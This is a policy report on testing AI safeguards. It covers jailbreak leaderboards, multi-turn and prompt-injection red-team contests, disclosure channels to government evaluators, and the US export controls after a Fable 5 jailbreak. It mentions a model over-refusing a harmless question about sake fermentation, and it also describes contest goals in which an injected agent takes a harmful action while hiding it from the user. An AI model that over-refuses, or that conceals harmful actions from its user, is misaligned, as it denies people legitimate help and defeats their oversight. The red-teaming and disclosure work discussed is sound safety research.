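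*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' APIs. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim.

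The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each of the 1,500 is a reusable template that can be used with any harmful request, so "1,000 attempts" means 1,000 templates rather than 1,000 messages.

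FAR.AI tested the templates in stages because running every template on every request would have cost too much. It first tried each template on eight requests in each domain. If a template worked on at least four in a domain, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new ones there, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a template a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set, or 54 requests.

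| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Total | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The full results don't support that, because no attack was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology. That was an improvement on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, which had ten universal jailbreaks in biology, but Grok 4.5 did no better overall in the other four domains.

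Gleave says biological safeguards are stronger because companies started with biology, the focus of their early commitments, and because dangerous questions are easier to separate from legitimate ones there. If so, Google and xAI could probably improve their other safeguards considerably with known methods.

The dollar figures include only what the companies charge for using their models, not the cost of building FAR.AI's tools or replacing banned accounts. They also depend on the method. The launch post puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. A stricter calculation, in which the attacker has to confirm that the attack is reliable and near-duplicates count for less, puts it at $206. The models rank the same under both methods, so the figures are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating a criminal's budget.

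A separate index from F5 (2026), which sells security products, supports the top and bottom of the ranking. When F5 added new models in August, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. Google has since released Gemini 4 and xAI has released Grok 4.7, so the July figures are not a reliable guide to either company's current products.

#### The Minimal Standard and the companies' response

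FAR.AI published the ranking together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds from reliably extracting practical help in the five domains. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models most need expensive testing.

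Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has weaknesses that its competitors have already shown how to fix, while one that passes has resisted only a basic set of attacks. The two companies whose models passed had worked with FAR.AI on earlier models, so their engineers may have had practice defending against its style of attack. That probably explains little of the gap, since most of the attacks' building blocks were public and anyone could have trained against them.

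FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and repair weaknesses. In general, Gleave says, developers respond very differently to its findings. One may treat a universal jailbreak as its most urgent problem, while another may reply, "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap." FAR.AI can't require a repair, but a published ranking lets customers see who has left known weaknesses open. FAR.AI plans to update the ranking as companies release new models and to add models with public weights, which Gleave says its team has never needed more than a few hours to break.

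### What 1,000 failures can prove

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,000 random attacks, but some such attacks might still work. If a proportion *p* of the attacks that FAR.AI's computer could have drawn would succeed, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence is about 0.3%. The rule of three gives the same result, since it puts the upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes.

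Because the pool is so large, even a rate of 0.3% could mean many universal jailbreaks. If the computer had drawn evenly from 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks, consistent with the result.

FAR.AI uses the same rule to calculate its $14,200 floor. If 0.3% of attacks succeed, an attacker would need about 333 on average to find one that works. FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least the floor, but this is too strong, because at that rate an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 attacks, for less than a third of the floor. The floor is the same for Grok 4.5's biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5's, so it reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't be used to rank the safeguards that held.

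The scoring weakens the result further. FAR.AI used automated graders, which counted an answer as a success only if it was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Its staff labelled 600 responses by hand to check the graders, which wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless responses as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders miss successes at random, an attack that works on 75% of requests would register on only about 58% and fail the final test. To register on 75%, it would have to work on about 98%. The 0.3% therefore bounds only the share of attacks that work almost every time. Attacks that work on 75% of requests could be more common, and would still be useful to a criminal.

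Most importantly, the bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same building blocks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the weaker models, the red-teamer's attacks succeeded about 26 times as often as random ones made from the same building blocks. The red-teamer's 500 failures against the two strongest models put a separate bound of about 0.6% on the success rate of attacks this person would design, but another expert might do better. The 1,000 failures provide no bound for attacks outside the collection.

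### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach based on the model's replies, are the largest group missing from the collection. FAR.AI left them out because they cost too much to run against so many requests, but it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the strongest models.

Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 closed models with roughly 30,000 fixed single prompts and nearly 7,000 adaptive attacks that developed over a conversation, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). About 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the longer attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For Anthropic's models, success rates rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that Amazon's models were harder to break in conversation,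 by almost 35 percentage points for one of them. A ranking based on fixed prompts can therefore put the models in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying over a conversation. One version of Grok failed 88% of the longer attacks, and switching on its reasoning mode cut that rate roughly in half.

Federal investigators in the United States found something similar with consumer chatbots. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, but each produced a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. The investigators tested older versions than FAR.AI did, and needed only one successful plan from each chatbot instead of a universal jailbreak. Their result is still a reason not to treat a clean leaderboard score as protection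 against a person who keeps trying.

Tests of the GPT-5.6 family produced different results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the released GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI's repairs and FAR.AI's decision to exclude adaptive attacks may each be part of the reason. FAR.AI's test can't separate these explanations, but it did check the product customers were using.

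Tests on released models can also cover companies that would never have invited outside testers, and compare them with competitors. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a newer Gray Swan comparison covering 17 benchmarks. Two Gemini 4 models did best against prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. This doesn't conflict with Google's poor result in FAR.AI's test, which used different models and covered different threats. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

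All of FAR.AI's 360 requests were harmful, so its results don't show how often the strongest models turn away honest users. Gleave says that Claude Fable 5 once treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Scale Labs runs a public leaderboard that scores models separately on their tendency to produce harmful content and their tendency to refuse harmless requests. If FAR.AI added a similar refusal score, buyers could see how much usefulness Anthropic and OpenAI had given up for their clean results.

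## How findings reach government evaluators

The companies in FAR.AI's July ranking saw its findings before the public did. A government evaluator might learn of such a finding the same day, months later or never, depending on who did the testing and what agreements the tester had signed. UK AISI and CAISI learn about safeguard failures from their own tests, from companies' summaries of a partner's work, directly from partners, from partners that a government has hired, through public flaw-reporting schemes, and from each other.

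### Tests the institutes run themselves

Government teams get the most detail when they do the testing themselves. In 2025, UK AISI staff devised the attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards, read the answers they extracted and sent OpenAI the reports, so the institute had the full record before OpenAI did. Regular meetings also gave its staff a chance to learn which flaws OpenAI had fixed.

Detail is lost when findings pass from the technical team to the officials who act on them. CAISI coordinates its evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, under the remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. A defence official would probably get more from a short account of what the model gave away and how hard it was to extract than from the wording of the attack. The institutes also have no first-hand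 knowledge of models they never receive, and UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1.

### Summaries from the company

When a private partner finds a flaw in a checkpoint before launch, it sends its results to the company first, and engineers try to repair the flaw. On launch day the company publishes a system card with a few sentences about the partner's work, which UK AISI and CAISI can read at the same time as the public.

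OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). The assessors included METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). OpenAI wrote that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

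OpenAI decides what is relevant, and its summaries can leave out most of what another tester would want, as its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra does. Partners sometimes publish their own longer reports after OpenAI has reviewed them, as METR and Irregular did for GPT-5. A company could also privately send a partner's full report to an institute it has an agreement with, but there is no public count of how often this happens.

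An official who reads that METR tested a model may also overestimate the significance of the testing. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work on those models as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, and said it did not provide meaningful oversight.

### Competition data sent to governments

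Public competitions have given governments much more detail. Gray Swan ran its Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how UK AISI and its American counterpart coordinated the judging. AI systems gave a quick first verdict, and experts from the institute could rule on appeals, so government staff saw some of the attacks while the contest was still running. The public saw less, because Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models in its results anonymous at the companies' request.

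A later contest had clearer rules about who received what. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against AI agents running on 13 models. To succeed, contestants generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

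Gray Swan then gave each company that took part the complete attack data on its own models and on the models with public weights, and gave UK AISI and CAISI the full set. The public got the testing software and only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked against Qwen, a Chinese model with public weights, and had failed against every closed model. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* confirms that the company has handed over the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the American institute plans to use the data to improve its own security measurements and to advise on the design of later contests.

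This arrangement lets the institutes see things that no single company can. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. OpenAI would presumably like to see those 44 attacks, but under the sharing rules they go to Anthropic and the two governments. OpenAI does receive extra data on models with public weights, but this is much less useful to it because attacks on weak models rarely work on strong ones. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Government staff could warn OpenAI about the 44 attacks, if their agreements with Anthropic allow it.

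According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan ran the competition again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, with both institutes as partners. If Gray Swan shares the data from each round, as it did after the first, governments have a nearly continuous record of which attacks work on current models.

This arrangement would be harder to copy for biological weapons. In a prompt injection contest, the harmful acts take place in simulated mailboxes and code repositories, so the organiser can share hundreds of thousands of attempts without sharing instructions for hurting anyone. A biology contest would produce dangerous answers along with the attacks.

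### Partners hired by governments

A government can also hire the testers itself, and then the findings go to it first. In February 2026 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, chose a consortium led by FAR.AI to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. SecureBio and SaferAI, a risk-modelling nonprofit, are members, and three other organisations are subcontractors. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project in which the consortium will agree on threat scenarios and thresholds in workshops with the AI Office, build evaluations, red-team models, and regularly brief the Commission on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities.

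The consortium will also help develop standard reporting procedures for these risks. These could matter as much as the tests, since officials could then compare results from different contractors. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has six lots, five of them for specific risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. According to the notice, the AI Office wants outside help to monitor compliance and assess risks.

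SecureBio (2026) describes its European contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. CAISI also has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, according to NIST.

Testers hired by a government can tell it everything they find, but they may have less access than a company's own partners. FAR.AI's work for governments covers models already on sale, so its testers may not have the helpful-only versions, classifier scores and design documents that a company gives those partners. Governments could try to get around this by hiring organisations that also test for the companies, as FAR.AI and SecureBio do. SecureBio is also reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, according to NDTV. But such an organisation may not be allowed to use what it learned under a company's contract when it works for a government.

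### Flaw-reporting schemes

People who find a flaw without any agreement usually have to start with the company, and many companies have no channel for reporting it. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing both for pay and for free, so he has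 an interest in better disclosure channels, but the account of the email is specific enough that the company could contradict it.

Britain has tried to improve the companies' reporting channels through advice. UK AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, on its post *From bugs to bypasses*, about adapting software disclosure methods to AI safeguards. They suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on UK AISI's experience as a judge in the 2025 Gray Swan contest, as Professional Security reported. They also thought the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce risk much as vulnerability disclosure does for software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Reports to these programmes still go to the company, so better programmes would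 speed up repairs without necessarily informing the government.

In the United States, someone who finds a flaw can report it directly to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which accepts reports about any company's system. Longpre and colleagues found in their survey that CISA's form has 18 to 20 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form. CISA's form is for security incidents, so a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm may not qualify. Few of the AI researchers they spoke to knew about CISA or the other bodies that coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities.

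To reduce this work, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting tool released in July 2026. The finder goes through eight steps, answers at least six required questions, and then either downloads the report or sends it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The tool feeds reports to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped finders and companies coordinate software fixes since 1988. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, along with coordination bodies, incident databases and the OECD. UK AISI and CAISI would probably see a report only if a recipient passed it on.

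### Exchanges between governments

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation of a model before its release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They mainly tested its biological, cyber and software abilities. They also tried jailbreaks, and the model gave "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes noted that this failure matched earlier research on AI systems, but readers did not learn how the safeguards had failed.

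Joint testing avoids some of the difficulty of sending findings abroad. Both institutes had working arrangements with Anthropic, so they could share findings about a model that each was allowed to see. If only one has tested a model, it may need the company's permission to share what it found. CAISI's newer agreements also allow classified testing, and CAISI could share those results only with people cleared to receive them.

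The White House has asked that U.S. authorities test new models first, so UK AISI may depend on CAISI for early warning of a flaw. That makes this route more important to Britain. How much CAISI would pass on is not public.

### Whether a partner may volunteer a finding

If a private partner finds a universal jailbreak a week before launch and believes the company is not taking it seriously, its contract determines whether it can warn CAISI or UK AISI. In November 2025 OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with pre-deployment assessors. These are the best public evidence of such terms.

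Two of the three excerpts bind a "Supplier". The supplier keeps the right to use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but OpenAI must first approve any publication or disclosure in writing. OpenAI's confidential information includes the supplier's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. The supplier may not disclose any of this, and neither excerpt makes an exception for governments.

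OpenAI defines its unreleased models to include versions and snapshots that the public never received. Results from a helpful-only model, or from a checkpoint that differs from the released one, would therefore remain confidential even after the model launches.

The third excerpt is worded differently and seems to come from another kind of agreement. Confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial work based on generally available models. The excerpt also allows disclosures required by law or a court order. The partner must then try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

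The exception for disclosures required by law would cover a subpoena or a statute that obliged the tester to report, but not a voluntary warning to CAISI. A request from CAISI would not normally be enough either, because its arrangements with developers and evaluators are voluntary. Under the published wording, a partner therefore cannot volunteer a finding about an unreleased model without OpenAI's written consent. OpenAI could give that consent in advance, and its full contracts may contain permissions that the excerpts leave out.

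Other evidence suggests that such permissions are uncommon. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking companies to add exceptions to their non-disclosure agreements for notifying governments. They quote Anthropic's bounty terms, which bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without express consent. They also quote OpenAI's, which cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is also unclear whether a participant who found that one jailbreak worked on several companies' models could tell the other companies.

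The most permissive terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave found are in Anthropic's newer programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Submitters can presumably also report it to governments. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to pressure on Anthropic after the U.S. government cut off access to the model, days after its launch, because of an alleged cyber jailbreak.

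Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, subject to narrow redactions. Governments can learn of problems this way, but only after the work is finished, and they need warning of an unfixed jailbreak much sooner.

The Fable 5 case also shows why a company might resist a carve-out. If a government may withdraw a product over a jailbreak, a partner's mistaken report could be very expensive, and OpenAI gives factual accuracy as one of its reasons for reviewing partners' publications. A company might also give partners less access if it expected them to go to the authorities. These worries are reasonable, but a narrow clause could address most of them. It could apply only to severe findings, name the institute that may receive them, and require the partner to send the company a copy. Government testers with access to the model could then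 check the claim before anyone acted on it.

The second excerpt creates a further problem for organisations that work for both sides, because it forbids the supplier to *use* confidential information for anything except its services to OpenAI. If FAR.AI or SecureBio has signed similar terms, its staff could not use a weakness they found in a pre-release test to guide their work for the European Commission. The third excerpt exempts information that a partner develops independently, but only if the people who developed it had no access to the confidential material. A small nonprofit might not have enough specialists to keep two separate teams, as a large firm could.

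METR, an outside partner, restricts information about an unreleased model to the researchers working on it. This protects companies against leaks, but it also leaves few people able to recognise that a government ought to be told.

### What a government team needs to know

A message that someone has broken a model's biological safeguards would be of little use to UK AISI by itself. To repeat the attack, its staff would need the exact inputs, the settings, the replies and the number of tries. Successful attacks often fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, a large share failed, and the success rate for the Claude and GPT families was only somewhere above 50%. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight, so a team that gave up after three tries would dismiss a real flaw that often.

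The team also needs the precise version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and which country they were in, since laws differ. "Claude" could mean any of several models, with or without extended reasoning, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Settings can also change the result. In the reruns, attacks on the Chinese model Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 35% with it off.

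A government could overestimate the danger if it doesn't know what access the testers had. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would have to find out both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The effort an attack took is easy to misreport, even with complete data. The contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that contestants submitted for judging, because contestants could try an attack privately first. A briefing could give either figure as "the success rate". For a jailbreak found by experts, a team would also want to know the hours spent, the failed attempts and the accounts lost.

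Finally, the team needs to know whether the company has fixed the flaw, who checked the fix, and on which version. The team may need to warn other agencies about an open flaw, and it needs to retest a repaired one. A company may describe a flaw as fixed when it has blocked one attack but left the underlying weakness in place, or when nobody outside the company has been able to check, as happened with the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards.

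Government specialists can often judge the harmful answers in a report better than the rest of it. As the work on Anthropic's nuclear classifier showed, officials may know things about a weapon that no company is allowed to know. Companies grade jailbreaks by their own, often unpublished rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a top-severity flaw at one company might barely matter to another. If a report omits the answers, the government has to rely on the company's grade.

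### Why attack details go to few people

A working attack is much more dangerous to circulate than the news that a model has a weakness. In the Gray Swan contest, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one contestant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If that text had leaked, it would have exposed several companies at once, and each would have stayed exposed until it responded. Models with public weights might never be repaired.

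The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the details. If, for illustration, each organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *k* organisations is 1 − 0.98^*k*, or about 6% for three organisations and 45% for 30. METR's accidental exposure of a database this spring shows that careful organisations make mistakes.

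Companies also have reasons for secrecy that benefit the public less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain why some reports go unanswered, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. That fear would also give a company reason to avoid describing a flaw to a government in writing.

Gray Swan gave each recipient a different portion of the data, which shows that organisers can share data with governments without publishing it. But companies did not receive the attacks that had succeeded against their rivals. Under a Frontier Model Forum agreement, members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

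They also propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and keep the details secret for a limited period while the companies fixed their systems. Prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but the finder could describe the work in general terms once the period ended.

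A clearinghouse would have difficulty deciding when a flaw was fixed. A software company can usually close a vulnerability with a patch, and users can check that it works. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term effort instead, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 partly support Google's view, since the institute kept finding new universal jailbreaks after each round of repairs. A clearinghouse might never be able to confirm that a weakness was gone, so it would probably need a fixed deadline for disclosure.

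## What governments can require and what they do with findings

A government evaluator that learns of a weak safeguard often cannot make the company fix it. Most outside testing of closed models depends on agreements that companies can decline or end. The European Union and three American states have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, but these laws mainly cover documents, audits and accidents. In June 2026 the United States used its export rules to take two models off the market within hours.

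### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities.

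The order contains nothing about testing safeguards. Officials could comply fully with it, measuring how well a model hacks but never attacking the classifiers that protect the public product. Biological and chemical risks don't count towards the threshold.

Trump's AI order allows access for up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply. A May draft had allowed up to 90, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Thirty calendar days would just fit the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard recommends, if the company gave the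 full period and the testers could start at once.

The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, and a company can decline to take part without breaking the law.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by early August and told a handful of companies that they would not publish it. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview.

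The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a definition of covered models that includes general-purpose models matching or exceeding "today's most advanced models". That definition is much broader than the order's cyber threshold and could bring biology within the reviews. It is unknown whether the reviewers test safeguards. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details need to stay secret but argues that there is no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model; publishing those would reveal very little to an attacker.

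The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents on the federal AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House's cyber office still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because the White House asked in September that American officials test new models first.

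In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. They also had it remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models internally, but the public had to rely largely on the companies for news of its findings.

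### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

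The order's legal basis is not public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without consultation. The regulations most clearly cover a model's weights, but those stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Claude. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software running on American computers. The government could still argue that dangerous answers are controlled technology, and that a complete ban was a sensible precaution because the safeguards could not block them. Under that argument, the order's legality would depend partly on how good the safeguards were.

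The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed official who called the controls "a last resort". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company reran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, some of them much weaker, and that all of them could produce it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter that similarly argued the finding added little.

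Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but others could easily check this part of its defence, because most of the models it used for comparison were commercially available and both Amazon and the government had the original report. The comparison shows that the answers Amazon extracted were not especially dangerous, but is weaker evidence about what else a determined attacker might have got from Fable 5.

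Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Government testers at CAISI evaluated both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Officials had told CAISI not to publish, so the public knows its verdict only through Anthropic, which benefits from it.

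The government first restored access to Mythos 5, which has fewer technical safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use it because "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Given the model's weaker technical safeguards, the government was presumably relying on the choice of customers. Choosing them by nationality had also harmed defence. The original ban shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

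### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's own commitments go further on safeguards than the executive order. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide new safeguards for independent testing.

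Someone still has to decide which jailbreaks are significant. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first if Anthropic's comparison is right, and probably low on the second. A universal jailbreak for hacking that preserved a strong model's abilities would score high on both. An agreed scale would have given the government and Anthropic something more specific to argue about in June. The scale would work better if someone other than the affected company did the scoring.

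The June order also affected other companies. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary order created compulsory pre-approval in practice. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on AI, has since said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* No published rule defines cooperation, so a company can't be sure that it can decline a test without facing export controls.

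### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

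The third layer comes closest to a general promise of outside safeguard testing, but companies could keep it in very different ways. One might pay a red team to attack its classifiers for a month, while another might ask an accounting firm to confirm that the classifiers exist and that staff review the alerts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the published descriptions mention no duty to send them to CAISI.

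The companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the auditors will be hired at least a month before the standards are due. The auditors could use that time to help set demanding standards, but an auditor who helps to write the rules is less independent when checking whether companies follow them.

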